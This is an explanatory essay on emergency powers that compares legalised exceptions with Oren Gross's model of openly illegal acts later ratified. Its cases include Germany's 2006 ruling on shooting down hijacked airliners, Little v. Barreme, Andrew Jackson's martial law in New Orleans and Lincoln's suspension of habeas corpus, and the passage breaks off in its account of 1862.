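# Breaking the law openly in an emergency, or making emergency powers legal

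## The choice between forgiving a broken law and writing an exception into it

An emergency power lets a government do in a crisis what the law otherwise forbids, such as holding people without trial, seizing property or using soldiers against civilians. Democracies have used such powers during wars, rebellions and terrorist campaigns, and lawyers disagree about how the law should treat them. Some want the law to authorise these acts beforehand and set conditions on them. Others want the acts to stay illegal. In their view, an official who believes that only a forbidden act will avert a disaster may commit it, but must then admit it and let the public decide whether to forgive or punish.

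### A hijacked airliner over Germany

On 5 January 2003 an armed man took over a light aircraft, circled above Frankfurt's bank towers and threatened to fly into the European Central Bank's headquarters unless he could make a telephone call to the United States. Two fighter jets and a police helicopter followed him while the police evacuated the city centre. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone. He made the call, landed, and did not resist arrest.

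Sixteen months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament wanted a rule for the next aircraft that might be used as a weapon, which could be an airliner full of passengers. It enacted one in the Aviation Security Act of January 2005. The air force first had to observe the aircraft, warn it and try to divert it. It could then force the aircraft to change course or land, threaten to shoot, and fire warning shots. If all of that failed and the circumstances indicated a plan to kill people with the aircraft, the defence minister or the minister's deputy could order the air force to shoot it down.

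Six frequent flyers brought a complaint, and the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the provision void. Part of the court's reasoning was that only the federal government as a whole could send the armed forces to a disaster affecting several German states, and that the forces could not use military weapons there. The Act, however, let a single minister send them whenever the cabinet could not decide in time, which its drafters expected to be the usual case.

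The other part concerned the passengers, who can do nothing to escape. A state that kills them to save people on the ground treats them as mere objects, which the guarantee of human dignity in the first article of the German constitution forbids. The judges rejected the argument that anyone who boards a plane consents to this risk, calling the consent a fiction. They also rejected the argument that the passengers are doomed anyway, because a short life has the same protection as a long one and nobody on the ground can be sure how short it will be. The state has a duty to protect the people in the target area, but it may do so only by means that the constitution allows. The guarantee of human dignity did not forbid shooting at an unmanned aircraft, or at one with only the attackers on board.

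Much of the evidence was about how little a minister would know. Vereinigung Cockpit, a pilots' association, told the judges that an interceptor can approach a suspect aircraft only to a limited extent, and that any view of the hijackers' aims would usually remain a guess to the end. It feared that the order to fire would come too early. A cabin crew organisation added that the situation on board could change within seconds, while news of it had to pass from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground.

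Parliament may not declare such a killing lawful in advance, but the judges did not decide how the criminal law should treat a minister who ordered one anyway. It remained open whether a criminal court would convict anyone for it.

In September 2007 the German defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, told the magazine *Focus* that he would give the order to shoot down a hijacked plane if there were no other way. He would have liked a clarification of the constitution, but the governing coalition could not agree on one, so in an emergency he would need a method "that goes above the law". DW's *Breach of Constitution?* (2007) collected the reactions. Burkhard Hirsch, a former vice-president of the German parliament, said that no minister of the Federal Republic had ever before openly declared that he would disregard the constitutional court and order a crime. Bernd Siebert, a defence specialist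 in Jung's party, thought that existing law ultimately left the decision to the minister.

### Four answers

Suppose an airliner stops answering the radio and turns towards a full stadium. The defence minister has a few minutes to act, but the law forbids an order to shoot it down, and no parliament can amend a constitution in that time. Legal theorists have proposed four answers.

The minister can obey the law, in which case the fighter pilots hold their fire. Oren Gross, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls this the business as usual model, in which ordinary law applies unchanged in an emergency. Justice David Davis gave the model its classic statement in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), when he held for the United States Supreme Court that the Constitution binds rulers in war as it does in peace. The government of Friedrich Merz, German chancellor since 2025, has taken this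 position on hijacked airliners. According to osna.fm's *German Government Bans Shooting Down Hijacked Civilian Aircraft, Citing Constitutional Law*, a deputy spokesman called the legal position "unequivocal" and would not comment on what Jung had said. The spokesman was restating the judgment of 2006, although the headline makes the ban sound new.

The legislature can instead act before the emergency comes. In *Models of accommodation*, Gross and Ní Aoláin (2009) give that name to all schemes that make some allowance for the pressures of an emergency while keeping the normal rules as far as possible. The exception may be in a statute, as in the German Act of 2005, or in the constitution. It may also be a warrant that a judge issues for a single case. Alan Dershowitz of Harvard Law School, the best-known advocate of this design, proposed it for torture. All of these are legalised emergency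 powers, meaning that the law permits officials in advance to do in an emergency what it otherwise forbids.

Business as usual and accommodation both rest on what *Law for all seasons* (Gross and Ní Aoláin, 2009) calls the assumption of constitutionality, which is that a government responding to a crisis must find its authority in the constitution and stay within the constitution's limits. Under business as usual, the government finds that authority in the ordinary rules, while accommodation adds special ones.

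Gross's own answer, the extra-legal measures model, drops the assumption. *Models of extra-legality* (Gross and Ní Aoláin, 2009) presents this model as a third beside the other two. The minister may give the order in an extreme emergency, but the order is illegal at the time, and the minister must say so publicly and submit to whatever judgment follows.

Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who wrote his main works on the subject in the 1920s, denied that law could govern such a case. In his state of exception, whoever has the power to decide that the legal order must give way suspends it. A minister who acts during the suspension does not break the law, because no law is in force. Gross also sends the official outside the law, but under Gross's proposal the law stays in force and the official has violated it.

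Jung's position does not fit neatly into either approach. As Gross requires, he was open about what he would do, and he said it years before any such flight. But he also said that "other rules apply" when there is a common danger or a danger to the democratic order. He was claiming that some higher law would make him right, whereas an official who followed Gross would admit doing wrong and ask the public what should follow from it.

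### One order under different laws

Under three of the four answers, the airliner may crash in the same field and the same people may die, so it is fair to ask why the legal label should matter to anyone but lawyers.

Whether the order is called legal or illegal matters partly because it determines who decides. Under the Act of 2005, parliament had decided in advance that some killings of this sort were permissible, and the minister only had to find that the case was one of them. If the order is illegal, the minister still decides whether to fire, but a court, a parliament or the voters later decide whether to excuse the minister, whereas Schmitt's official makes both decisions.

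The label also changes what the official and his subordinates risk. A minister who kept to the conditions of the Act had a complete defence to any prosecution. Jung and the pilot would have had none they could rely on, since the Federal Constitutional Court had left the criminal question open. A pilot who fires on an order like Jung's has only a minister's assurance to protect him, rather than a valid statute. Because illegal orders need willing subordinates, this risk is a check of a kind, though it works against the justified order as much as against the rash one.

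A statute that allows a minister to have an aircraft shot down remains in force after the emergency, and the next minister can apply it to a different kind of danger. Breaking the law leaves its text unchanged, but may still set a precedent, because a minister who gave the order illegally and stayed in office has shown the next one that this is possible.

A minister who is prosecuted for breaking the law in an emergency can plead the necessity defence, the argument that breaking the law was the lesser evil. This defence is part of ordinary criminal law and gives nobody permission in advance, so the minister learns only at the trial whether the court agrees. The legislature can spare the minister that trial by passing an act of indemnity, a statute that shields officials from liability for illegal acts already done. A government with a loyal majority can often expect to get one, so the prospect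 of judgment may not deter its ministers much.

Ratification is the broader term for any later decision, by a legislature or by the voters, to approve or forgive an illegal official act. An act of indemnity is one form of it, and re-electing a minister who campaigned on their decision to break the law could be another. Ratification does not necessarily make the act legal. For example, voters can re-elect the minister while a court still orders the state to pay damages to the passengers' families.

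Habeas corpus is the right of a detained person to have a court decide whether the detention is lawful. In prolonged emergencies, it is among the first things governments try to set aside, because it hinders them from holding suspects on thin evidence. Legislatures attach sunset clauses to emergency statutes to address the objection that the powers will outlive the danger. A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so it works only if legislators are willing to let the power expire.

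### Five questions

The four answers are types, and real governments mix them. Five questions make it possible to compare what governments have actually done:

1. Who decides that there is an emergency?
2. Does the check on the official come before the act or after it?
3. Does the official openly admit the act?
4. What does the official stand to lose?
5. What remains in the law when the emergency ends?

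The worry about who declares an emergency is that this person usually gains power from it. Involving more people in the decision takes more time. The German judges wanted the whole cabinet to decide on sending the armed forces, but thought there would clearly be no time for that in most hijackings. A more recent exercise suggests that a cabinet can move faster than they supposed. osna.fm's *German Government Conducts Complex Drill to Counter Civilian Aircraft Kidnapping Threat* describes ministers, chaired by Merz, making time-critical decisions, partly over secure channels, about a stolen civilian plane that crossed the country from south to north, with a large public event as its possible target. Two Eurofighters intercepted the plane and escorted it to an airfield in northern Germany. Because the exercise ended in a landing, it is weak evidence about how the same ministers would handle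 an order to fire.

The second question is about timing, because the facts available to whoever reviews an act depend on when they review it. Ten minutes into the Frankfurt hijacking, the man in the aircraft looked like an attacker, but by the half-hour he had turned out to be a confused person who wanted to make a telephone call. A judge or cabinet approving an act beforehand has only the early information, while a jury also has what emerged later. But a jury cannot undo a shooting, and knowing the outcome may make it judge an honest mistake more harshly than the evidence at the time justified.

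The third question hardly arises in the German case, because officials could not hide the wreck of an airliner. It matters a great deal for detention, surveillance and interrogation, which officials can keep secret for years. A scheme that depends on the official's confession is weakest in these cases, because the public cannot judge actions it doesn't know about.

An official who openly breaks the law in an emergency risks penalties ranging from brief bad press to prison, including civil damages and loss of office. A heavier penalty should discourage officials who are acting on a hunch. But it may equally discourage those who are right, and the officials least worried about punishment do not necessarily have the best judgment.

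The answer to the last question can depend on what a court has ruled out. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down the power in the Aviation Security Act to shoot down a hijacked airliner, but it saw no offence to human dignity in firing at an aircraft with nobody on board. Germany has since widened the powers of its armed forces against drones at home, in part by amending the same Act, as the Bundeswehr's *Rechtslage Inland* (2026) explains. Foreign drones had crossed into Danish and Polish airspace, and cheap production had put drones within reach of criminals. The wider powers will stay in the Act until a later parliament repeals them, even after the incursions have dropped out of the news.

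## Gross's proposal: act illegally, admit it, and let the public judge

Emergency powers tend to outlast the danger, and Oren Gross sees this as a reason for officials in an extreme emergency to break the law instead of having it changed for them. He set out this proposal, the extra-legal measures model, in *Chaos and Rules* (Gross 2003), a *Yale Law Journal* article published seventeen months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the United States and its allies were passing new counter-terrorism laws.

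### Three premises

Gross starts from three claims: that emergencies call for extraordinary responses, that constitutional arguments have seldom restrained a government facing an emergency, and that emergency measures tend to spread into ordinary law and stay there after the crisis ends.

The need for extraordinary responses counts against business as usual. People whose city is under attack expect their government to defend it, and few would accept defeat for the sake of a constitutional rule. A government that claims to follow the ordinary law will then break it quietly, or its lawyers will argue that the law never forbade what the government wants to do.

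Emergency measures can seep into ordinary law, which counts against accommodation. This happened in Britain. After bombs killed 21 people in two Birmingham pubs in November 1974, Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within days. It kept renewing or re-enacting the temporary provisions until a permanent statute of 2000 replaced them. Measures also spread from one group of suspects to another. In 1988 the British government let courts in Northern Ireland draw conclusions from a suspect's silence, defending the change largely as a weapon against paramilitary groups. Six years later Parliament adopted a similar rule for criminal suspects in England and Wales.

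The claim that constitutional arguments rarely restrain governments is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model, which assumes that an official who would ignore the constitution in a crisis would still worry about acting illegally. The difference must lie in who faces the consequences. A constitutional argument is usually about what the government as a whole may do, and judges who hear it during a crisis tend to defer to the government. An official who has admitted a crime could personally be prosecuted, sued or dismissed, and the people who decide on it will do so later, when they are calmer.

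### The act, the admission and the verdict

Under Gross's model, the defence minister who orders the air force to shoot down an airliner must believe that the order is necessary to protect the public from a calamity. The minister must then admit giving the order and admit that it was illegal. The minister also explains what the air force knew and why no lawful measure would have worked. The public decides how to respond, either directly or through its representatives, and the minister bears the consequence.

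The minister must give the order before knowing how the public will judge it. Gross expects this uncertainty to make acting illegally riskier and to slow any rush to do so. A minister who has strong evidence, and thinks most citizens would agree on seeing it, can take the risk, while one acting on a hunch should hesitate. The uncertainty has this effect only if there is a real chance that the public will reject the action and if the public can tell a good case from a bad one, which are both empirical questions.

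Gross counts many kinds of decision as approval or rejection, and they differ in what they do to the law:

| Who decides | Approval | Rejection | Legal effect of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Passes an act of indemnity, or pays the official's damages | Refuses relief, or impeaches the official | An indemnity removes liability; a payment leaves the court's judgment standing |
| Prosecutor | Declines to bring charges | Prosecutes | None, and a later prosecutor may take another view |
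| Jury | Acquits despite proof of guilt | Convicts | Ends one prosecution and sets no rule |
| Head of state | Pardons | Lets the sentence stand | Lifts the punishment, while the act remains a crime for everyone else |
| Voters | Re-elect the official | Vote the official out | None |

These bodies can disagree, as when a jury convicts a minister whom the president then pardons.

Gross has a moral reason for wanting the public to be able to approve an act without making it legal. Following the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, Gross distinguishes the "obvious question", which is what to do, from the "tragic question", which is whether any of the options is free of serious wrong. For the airliner, the answer to the obvious question might be to shoot, but the answer to the tragic question would still be no, because the state would have killed passengers who had done nothing. Someone who asks only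 the obvious question will regard the matter as closed once shooting would save more lives than it takes, and a statute that makes the order lawful encourages this. If the order stays illegal, the minister still owes the families an account and perhaps compensation, even if everyone agrees that shooting was the least bad option. The public can then forgive the minister without accepting a general rule that the state may shoot down airliners.

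### What Gross takes from Locke and Jefferson

Long before Gross, John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that a ruler may act against the law for the public good. He called this power prerogative. Locke reasoned that legislatures are slow and cannot foresee everything, so the executive must sometimes act "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". His example was pulling down an innocent man's house to stop the fire next door from spreading.

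Locke left the people to judge whether a ruler had used prerogative well, but he gave them few means of doing so. They mostly acquiesce, and if a ruler abuses the power and no judge on earth can settle the dispute, they can only "appeal to heaven", by which Locke meant that they may revolt. He also wrote that good princes have been the most dangerous to liberty, because worse successors claim as a right of the office what the people tolerated in a good prince.

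In an 1810 letter to John Colvin, the former president Thomas Jefferson argued that obeying written law is a high duty but saving the country is a higher one, and that losing the country by scrupulous obedience would mean losing the law as well. He wrote that the line between the two duties is hard to draw, but a good officer must draw it "at his own peril" and "throw himself on the justice of his country". Jefferson had reasoned the same way about buying Louisiana from France in 1803, which he thought the Constitution did not authorise. He compared himself to a guardian who invests a ward's money in neighbouring land and, when the ward comes of age, tells him he may disown the purchase.

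Gross keeps Locke's premise that no lawmaker can foresee every danger, and Jefferson's demand that officials expose themselves to judgment. He differs from Locke mainly on consent. Locke treats prerogative as a rightful power of the ruler, which the people accept in general and mostly by saying nothing. Gross gives the official no such right. The people must approve or reject a particular act after it has happened, and their silence does not count as approval. This addresses Locke's own worry about successors, because the next official inherits no general power and has to ask again.

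### Captain Little and the Flying Fish

Gross illustrates the whole sequence with a case that began in 1799, when the United States and France were fighting an undeclared naval war and Congress had banned trade with French territory. The statute let the president instruct navy captains to seize American ships on the high seas if they were sailing to a French port, but not if they were coming from one. But when the secretary of the navy sent the statute to his captains, he told them in an accompanying letter to catch American vessels sailing under foreign papers "bound to or from French ports".

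Chief Justice John Marshall, in *Little v. Bareme* (1804, now usually spelled *Barreme*), understood why the executive had read the statute so broadly. Traders could easily evade a ban that the navy could enforce in only one direction.

On 2 December 1799 Captain George Little of the frigate *Boston* captured the *Flying Fish* on its way from Jérémie, in what is now Haiti, to the Danish island of St Thomas. Little took it for an American ship, but it was Danish. The trial judge ordered the return of the ship and its cargo but refused the owner damages, because Little had good reason to suspect the ship was American. A circuit court reversed the refusal of damages, and the Supreme Court agreed, because Little would have had no authority to seize the ship on that voyage even if it had been American.

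The remaining question was whether the order excused Little. Marshall admitted that he had at first wanted to excuse an officer who obeyed his superiors and let the owner claim against the government instead, but his colleagues changed his mind. He concluded that an instruction from the executive "cannot change the nature of the transaction", so Little had to pay the damages himself.

Little then asked Congress for the money. President Jefferson approved the act for his relief on 17 January 1807, and it directed the Treasury to cover the damages, interest and charges. The act, in the U.S. Congress' *Private Acts of the Ninth Congress of the United States*, refers to the Supreme Court's decision and has no clause declaring the capture lawful. Congress therefore ratified the capture without making it legal. The shipowner was compensated and Little was not ruined, while the rule that a presidential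 order is no defence stayed intact.

But the case lacks the earlier steps of the model. Little was following an order that looked valid, in support of a trade embargo, rather than choosing to break the law to avert a disaster. Nobody admitted a breach, because the navy's leaders thought they were applying the statute. The secretary who had misread it paid nothing.

The deterrent may also have been weaker than Gross needs. Pfander and Hunt (2010), in *Public Wrongs and Private Bills*, studied the petitions that federal officers sent to Congress before the Civil War and found that reimbursement was relatively routine. An officer who expects Congress to pay has less to fear from a court. Most of these petitions came from officers doing their ordinary work in good faith, so they are weak evidence of how Congress would have treated an official who had knowingly broken the law in a crisis. But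 the practice had an advantage that Gross would recognise, because judges could declare an act illegal without bankrupting the officer. Pfander and Hunt observe that modern American courts often avoid deciding whether the official broke the law.

### General Jackson's fine

Andrew Jackson, the general who later became president, knew that martial law was legally doubtful when he declared it in New Orleans. He had arrived in December 1814 to defend the city against a British invasion, and asked two lawyers about it. One of them, Edward Livingston, thought it "unknown to the Constitution or laws of the U.S.", according to a passage from the historian Matthew Warshauer in Historia Obscura's *Andrew Jackson's Fine and the Place of Martial Law in American Politics* (2014). Jackson proclaimed martial law anyway on 16 December. Soldiers arrested people who were out after nine in the evening without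 a pass, and the army took horses, carts, muskets and cotton bales.

Jackson defeated the British on 8 January 1815. According to the National Park Service's *Winter 1814*, his refusal to restore civilian rule long after they had gone raised the lasting questions about civil liberty. In early March a state senator, Louis Louaillier, published an anonymous newspaper article calling for the return of ordinary law. Jackson arrested him. When the federal judge Dominick Hall granted a writ of habeas corpus for Louaillier, Jackson arrested the judge too. Jackson lifted martial law after official news of the peace reached him in mid-March. At the end of the month Hall, back on the bench, fined him $1,000 for contempt of court.

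Jackson paid the fine but did not make the admission that Gross requires. He never apologised, and he maintained that in similar circumstances he would "not refrain from a course equally bold", according to The Historic New Orleans Collection's *The Hero in Twilight*. His opponents attacked him over New Orleans in the presidential elections of 1824, which he lost, and 1828, which he won. After he retired, his friends campaigned for Congress to return the fine.

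Congress refunded the fine on 16 February 1844, almost 29 years after Hall imposed it. The refund act, in the U.S. Congress' *Acts of the Twenty-Eighth Congress of the United States*, is a single sentence. It repays the $1,000 with interest at six per cent a year, about $2,730 in all, and mentions neither martial law nor necessity.

Supporters of the refund disagreed about what it meant. One, quoted by the legal blog Balkinization (2007) in a discussion of Warshauer's book, conceded that Jackson had "no Constitutional right" to declare martial law but thought the need to defend the city amply justified it. This is close to Gross's position. A speaker in The Congressional Globe, the record of debates, went further and maintained that Jackson "did not violate the Constitution", because extreme necessity had given him the power. A member of a U.S. Congress committee that considered an earlier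 bill wanted it only to express the legislature's wish to return the money, and to leave the rest for the present age and posterity to judge.

Such vagueness helps a bill pass, but it leaves later politicians free to decide what Congress approved. According to the History News Network, when Abraham Lincoln defended his own restrictions on civil liberties in the Civil War, he cited the refund as proof that Congress had approved of Jackson's martial law. Gross wants the public to forgive a person without creating a power, but Lincoln used Congress's forgiveness of Jackson to argue that the power existed.

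### The loaded weapon

Gross's case for illegality relies heavily on how the law changes when judges uphold an emergency measure. The best-known account of this effect is Justice Robert Jackson's dissent in *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). The army had ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave large parts of the West Coast. Fred Korematsu, an American citizen, stayed in his home town in California, and a court convicted him for it. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by six votes to three.

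Justice Jackson did not think judges should have tried to stop the army in wartime. He reasoned that an unconstitutional military order tends to last no longer than the emergency, but a judicial opinion upholding it lasts, and the principle behind it "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any official who can plausibly claim an urgent need. He would have reversed the conviction so that the courts at least did not lend the order their authority.

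The dissent supports Gross on one point, that a court's approval binds other courts, whereas a pardon or a refund does not. A later official can cite the refund to General Jackson, as Lincoln did, but no judge has to accept the argument. The difference is smaller than the dissent's image of the weapon suggests, because courts can also disown their precedents. The Supreme Court took more than seventy years to disown *Korematsu*, which Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) had been "gravely wrong the day it was decided".

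Mark Tushnet, an American constitutional scholar, reached a similar conclusion in *Defending Korematsu?*, also published in 2003. He would rather governments use emergency powers outside the constitution, with everyone aware that something extraordinary is happening, than have lawyers justify them as constitutional and so make them normal. He also reads American history as a slow process of social learning, in which each generation sees that the last one overreacted and avoids repeating that mistake, though it may make a new one when the threat changes. Tushnet relies more on this general awareness than Gross does, who wants the public to judge each act.

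In a 2004 article on torture, Gross called the official's conduct "official disobedience", by analogy with the civil disobedience of protesters who break a law openly and accept the penalty. In his later book with Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, he kept the sequence of illegal act, open admission and public judgment.

### How well the replies hold up

In a 1928 dissent about wiretapping by federal agents, Justice Louis Brandeis warned that crime is contagious and that a government that breaks the law breeds contempt for it. Gross replies that breaking the law in the right circumstances can strengthen commitment to it in the long run, because the public has to debate the violated principle and take responsibility for what officials did in its name. He argues that bending the law to fit each crisis does more damage, because nobody notices that a principle has been weakened.

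The two American cases differ on this. In the *Flying Fish* case, a court promptly and publicly held that the captain had broken the law, and the limit on presidential orders became firmer. The New Orleans affair looks more like contagion. Warshauer traced nine public figures who argued over both the refund and, later, habeas corpus in the Civil War. One of them, a Whig congressman who in 1844 had called necessity the "universal plea of tyrants", declared martial law in Maryland in 1863, the History News Network reports. Gross's reply therefore holds where someone with authority condemns the act before anyone forgives it, but it is much weaker where the public remembers only the forgiveness.

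Critics also point out that Gross sets no limit on what the public may ratify. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that no parliament could authorise the killing of innocent passengers, but under Gross's model a majority could approve that or something far worse. The removal of Japanese Americans was popular in 1942, and voters asked to judge the generals that year would very probably have thanked them. Under Gross's model the official takes a personal risk, has to give reasons, and cannot be sure of the verdict, but these procedural safeguards are all it can offer, and they do not protect a minority that the majority fears.

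Gross can fairly respond that the constitution did not protect this minority either, since Congress, the president and the Supreme Court all approved the policy through lawful channels. The rival models therefore share the problem, but his model still has it. Under his model, courts can award damages whatever the majority thinks, until the legislature passes an indemnity. The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus has made the related criticism that Gross concedes too much to Carl Schmitt.

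The reply on candour is the least convincing. Nothing in the model compels an official to confess. Gross draws on Jefferson, whose own conduct shows how easily an official can abandon candour when it becomes inconvenient. In August 1803, Jefferson wrote to Senator John Breckinridge that the Louisiana purchase went beyond the Constitution. Six days later he wrote again to ask that nobody raise the subject, in case France used it as a pretext to withdraw. He said Congress should do what was necessary *sub silentio* (in silence).

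A defender of the model can answer that an official who hides an illegal act gives up the chance of approval and will face a harsher public if the truth comes out. That is a good reason to confess when discovery is likely. But suppose an official expects a 10% chance of discovery, followed by certain punishment, and a 50% chance of punishment after confessing. Silence is then safer unless concealment would make the penalty more than five times as heavy. Captain Little brought his prize into Boston harbour and General Jackson posted soldiers in the streets, so neither could have kept his act secret, but an official may be able to hide a detention or wiretap. Officials can evade a warrant requirement too, but when they comply with it, a judge at least learns of the act, and Gross's model provides no such record.

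Gross faults accommodation for assuming that a government can keep emergencies separate from normal times, when in practice the exceptions spread and last. The final difficulty is that his own model seems to need the same separation, because officials may act illegally only in an extreme emergency and the public is supposed to judge them once calm has returned. The best available reply is that the public judges a single act, which is illegal both during the emergency and afterwards. Gross therefore does not need a declared period with a beginning and an end, and there is no special regime to extend.

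Gross's proposal works for an order to shoot down an aircraft, which is over in minutes, but it works badly for martial law, detention or surveillance, where officials break the law every day for months and would need a new admission and a new verdict each time. At New Orleans the danger had largely passed in January, but until March Jackson kept deciding whether there was still an emergency, and he arrested Judge Hall for trying to intervene. Hall could fine him only after Jackson himself had lifted martial law.

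## Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus, 1861 to 1866

Abraham Lincoln's measures in the first months of the American Civil War are a standard example in the debate over emergency powers, but scholars draw opposite lessons from them. Some say Lincoln did roughly what Gross recommends, which is to break the law to save the country, tell Congress, and ask it to approve. Others say he claimed that the Constitution gave him the powers he used. Both sides rely on the same message to Congress, in which Lincoln defended several measures in different ways.

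### The order to General Scott

Confederate troops took Fort Sumter, in Charleston harbour, in mid-April 1861. Lincoln called out 75,000 militia, declared a blockade of Southern ports and summoned Congress, but not to meet until 4 July. On 19 April a mob in Baltimore attacked a Massachusetts regiment on its way to Washington. Virginia had just voted to secede, so troops could reach the capital only through Maryland. The governor of Maryland authorised the destruction of railway bridges to keep more soldiers out, and secessionists cut the telegraph lines, as Ragsdale (2007) recounts in *Ex parte Merryman and Debates on Civil Liberties During the Civil War*.

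On 25 April, fearing that Maryland would secede too, Lincoln told Winfield Scott, the army's commanding general, to counter any attempt to arm its citizens against the government. Scott could bombard their cities and, "in the extremest necessity", suspend the writ of habeas corpus. On 27 April, Lincoln authorised him to suspend it anywhere along the troop route between Philadelphia and Washington. An officer acting under this order could arrest a civilian and refuse to justify the arrest to a judge. Lincoln gave the order secretly, according to *The Perils of Executive Power*. He extended it to New York in July and to Bangor, Maine, in October.

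### John Merryman and the chief justice

At two in the morning on 25 May 1861, soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland planter, at his home and took him to Fort McHenry near Baltimore. The army suspected him of being an officer in a secessionist company that held federal weapons. His lawyers petitioned Roger Taney, the chief justice of the United States, who also sat as a circuit judge for Maryland. Taney had written the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, which denied citizenship to black Americans, and he privately sympathised with the South.

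The record of the Maryland circuit court's *Ex parte Merryman* (1861) shows how little a judge could do to enforce the writ against the army. Taney ordered General George Cadwalader, who commanded the fort, to bring Merryman to court on 27 May. Cadwalader instead sent a colonel with a letter, in which he said the president had authorised him to suspend the writ and asked for a delay while he sought instructions. Taney ordered a marshal to bring in the general for contempt, but the soldiers at the fort would not let the marshal through the gate. The marshal could have called on local citizens for help, but Taney excused him from trying because the garrison was obviously stronger.

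Chief Justice Taney concluded that only Congress could suspend the writ. The suspension clause is in the first article of the Constitution, which deals with the legislature. English monarchs had lost the power to imprison people without explanation, and Taney could not believe that the Americans had given it to a president. President Jefferson had asked Congress for a suspension during Aaron Burr's conspiracy. Taney also objected that Lincoln had not told the courts or the public that he claimed this power. Taney had learned of the claim from Cadwalader's letter.

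Taney sent the opinion to Lincoln and left it to him to enforce the law. As Ragsdale points out, Taney never ordered Merryman's release, and so avoided giving an order that the army would ignore. Lincoln left no record of a reply. In July, a grand jury indicted Merryman for treason, accusing him of conspiring to destroy six railway bridges. He was released on $40,000 bail that summer, and prosecutors dropped the case in 1867 without trying him.

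Most early legal commentary supported Taney's view of who could suspend the writ. General Cadwalader's brother, a federal judge in Philadelphia, privately agreed with Taney too. Some officers did not wait for the president's permission. In Missouri, which Lincoln's order did not cover, General William Harney told a federal judge that the crisis obliged him to observe a "higher law", even if he appeared to violate the forms of ordinary law.

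### All the laws but one

In his *July 4th Message to Congress* (1861), Lincoln wrote that he believed the militia call and the blockade were "strictly legal". He had also called for volunteers to serve three years and ordered large additions to the regular army and navy while Congress was not sitting, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies. He wrote that he had ventured on these further measures, "whether strictly legal or not", in response to a popular demand and a public necessity, trusting that Congress would ratify them. He added that he believed he had done nothing beyond the constitutional powers of Congress.

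The famous phrase therefore refers to soldiers and ships. Lincoln turned to habeas corpus only in the next paragraph. There he offered what the legal historian David Currie (2006), in *The Civil War Congress*, calls a double defence, and did not ask for ratification.

Critics had reminded Lincoln that a president who swears to see the laws faithfully executed should not violate them himself. He replied that rebels were resisting every federal law in nearly a third of the states. He then supposed that the president could restore those laws by violating, to a very limited extent, a single one that protected more guilty people than innocent. "Are all the laws but one to go unexecuted", he asked, and the government itself go to pieces, to keep that one intact? He suggested that a president would break his oath if he let the government fall when he believed that violating one law could save it.

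Lincoln then denied that he had broken the law: "It was not believed that any law was violated." The Constitution allows suspension of habeas corpus when public safety requires it during a rebellion or invasion, but it does not specify which branch decides. He argued that the framers could not have intended to let a danger run its course until Congress assembled, since rebels might prevent it from assembling. He left Congress to decide whether to legislate on the matter.

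Lawyers commonly argue this way, denying a breach and then adding that any breach would be excusable, so the passage is weak evidence that Lincoln thought he had broken the law. Its justification also has no obvious limit, because an official who has weighed one law against all the others can do the same with the next.

Lincoln did break another law, the constitutional rule against spending money that Congress has not approved. In the spring of 1861 he had the Treasury advance $2 million to private individuals to buy military supplies, because he thought the government had too many disloyal officers to handle the money. He did not tell Congress until May 1862, after the House of Representatives had censured his former secretary of war, Simon Cameron, over the emergency purchases. Lincoln took responsibility, conceded that some of the steps had been "without any authority of law", and maintained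 that they had helped to save the government. This is the closest of his wartime statements to the admission that Gross requires, although it came a year late and under pressure.

By 1864 Lincoln was describing necessity differently. In a letter of 4 April to Albert Hodges, a Kentucky newspaper editor, he wrote that "measures, otherwise unconstitutional, might become lawful" if they were indispensable to preserving the Constitution by preserving the nation. He compared this to amputating a limb to save a life. He was explaining his policy on emancipation and black soldiers, and did not discuss habeas corpus. His argument fits poorly with Gross's model, in which an official may be forgiven for acting out of necessity, but necessity never makes the act lawful. Franz Josef Jung's remark that "other rules apply" in a common danger is closer to Lincoln's idea.

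### What Congress approved in August 1861

The Senate first considered a joint resolution in July that listed Lincoln's measures, including the suspension, and declared them as valid as if Congress had authorised them beforehand. Timothy Howe of Wisconsin defended it on grounds that Gross could accept. He thought the president might have exceeded his authority but deserved praise for it, and that the resolution contained no claim that he had acted lawfully at the time. Earlier in the debate, John Breckinridge of Kentucky had argued that one branch of government cannot indemnify another for violating the Constitution.

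Currie agrees with Howe, because the law has long allowed a principal to ratify what an agent did without permission. He finds a narrower objection from James Bayard of Delaware more persuasive. Under the blockade, the navy could seize a ship for a voyage that no statute had forbidden when it began, and the Constitution bars Congress from punishing people retroactively. Forgiving an official is easier to defend than making a third party bear the loss from the official's illegal act.

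The suspension drew the heaviest criticism. A Maryland senator complained that nobody had told him why the writ had been suspended in any particular case in his state, according to the Civil War Encyclopedia's *Congress of the United States, 1861*. Even John Sherman of Ohio, a loyal Republican, thought the president had no authority to suspend the writ or enlarge the army.

The resolution never came to a vote. Near the end of the session, its supporters attached a shorter version to a bill that set privates' pay at thirteen dollars a month. The third section of *An Act to increase the Pay of the Privates*, which became law on 6 August, legalised the president's acts, proclamations and orders "respecting the army and navy" and those relating to the militia or volunteers. The section contains no mention of habeas corpus.

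William Pitt Fessenden of Maine had assured doubtful colleagues that the new wording avoided "all questions with regard to the habeas corpus". But Senator James Grimes wrote to a correspondent in Iowa that the wording ratified every presidential act that needed or could receive ratification. Grimes's reading was arguable, since Lincoln had addressed his order to an army commander and a court might have called it an order respecting the army. A marginal note in the statute book also refers to five of Lincoln's proclamations, the last of which appears to be that of 10 May, which authorised suspension in Florida.

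Congress probably did not approve the suspension in 1861, because the senators replaced a text that named it with one that did not. Essential Civil War Curriculum's *Civil Liberties During the Civil War* therefore goes too far in stating that Congress ratified the president's actions "in all respects". Those words appear in the statute, but they describe how fully it legalised the military measures.

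### The wider suspension and the Act of 1863

The administration kept arresting civilians without a statute authorizing it. In August 1862 the War Department suspended the writ in cases connected with the militia draft. On 24 September Lincoln extended the suspension nationwide to anyone who interfered with the draft or enlistment.

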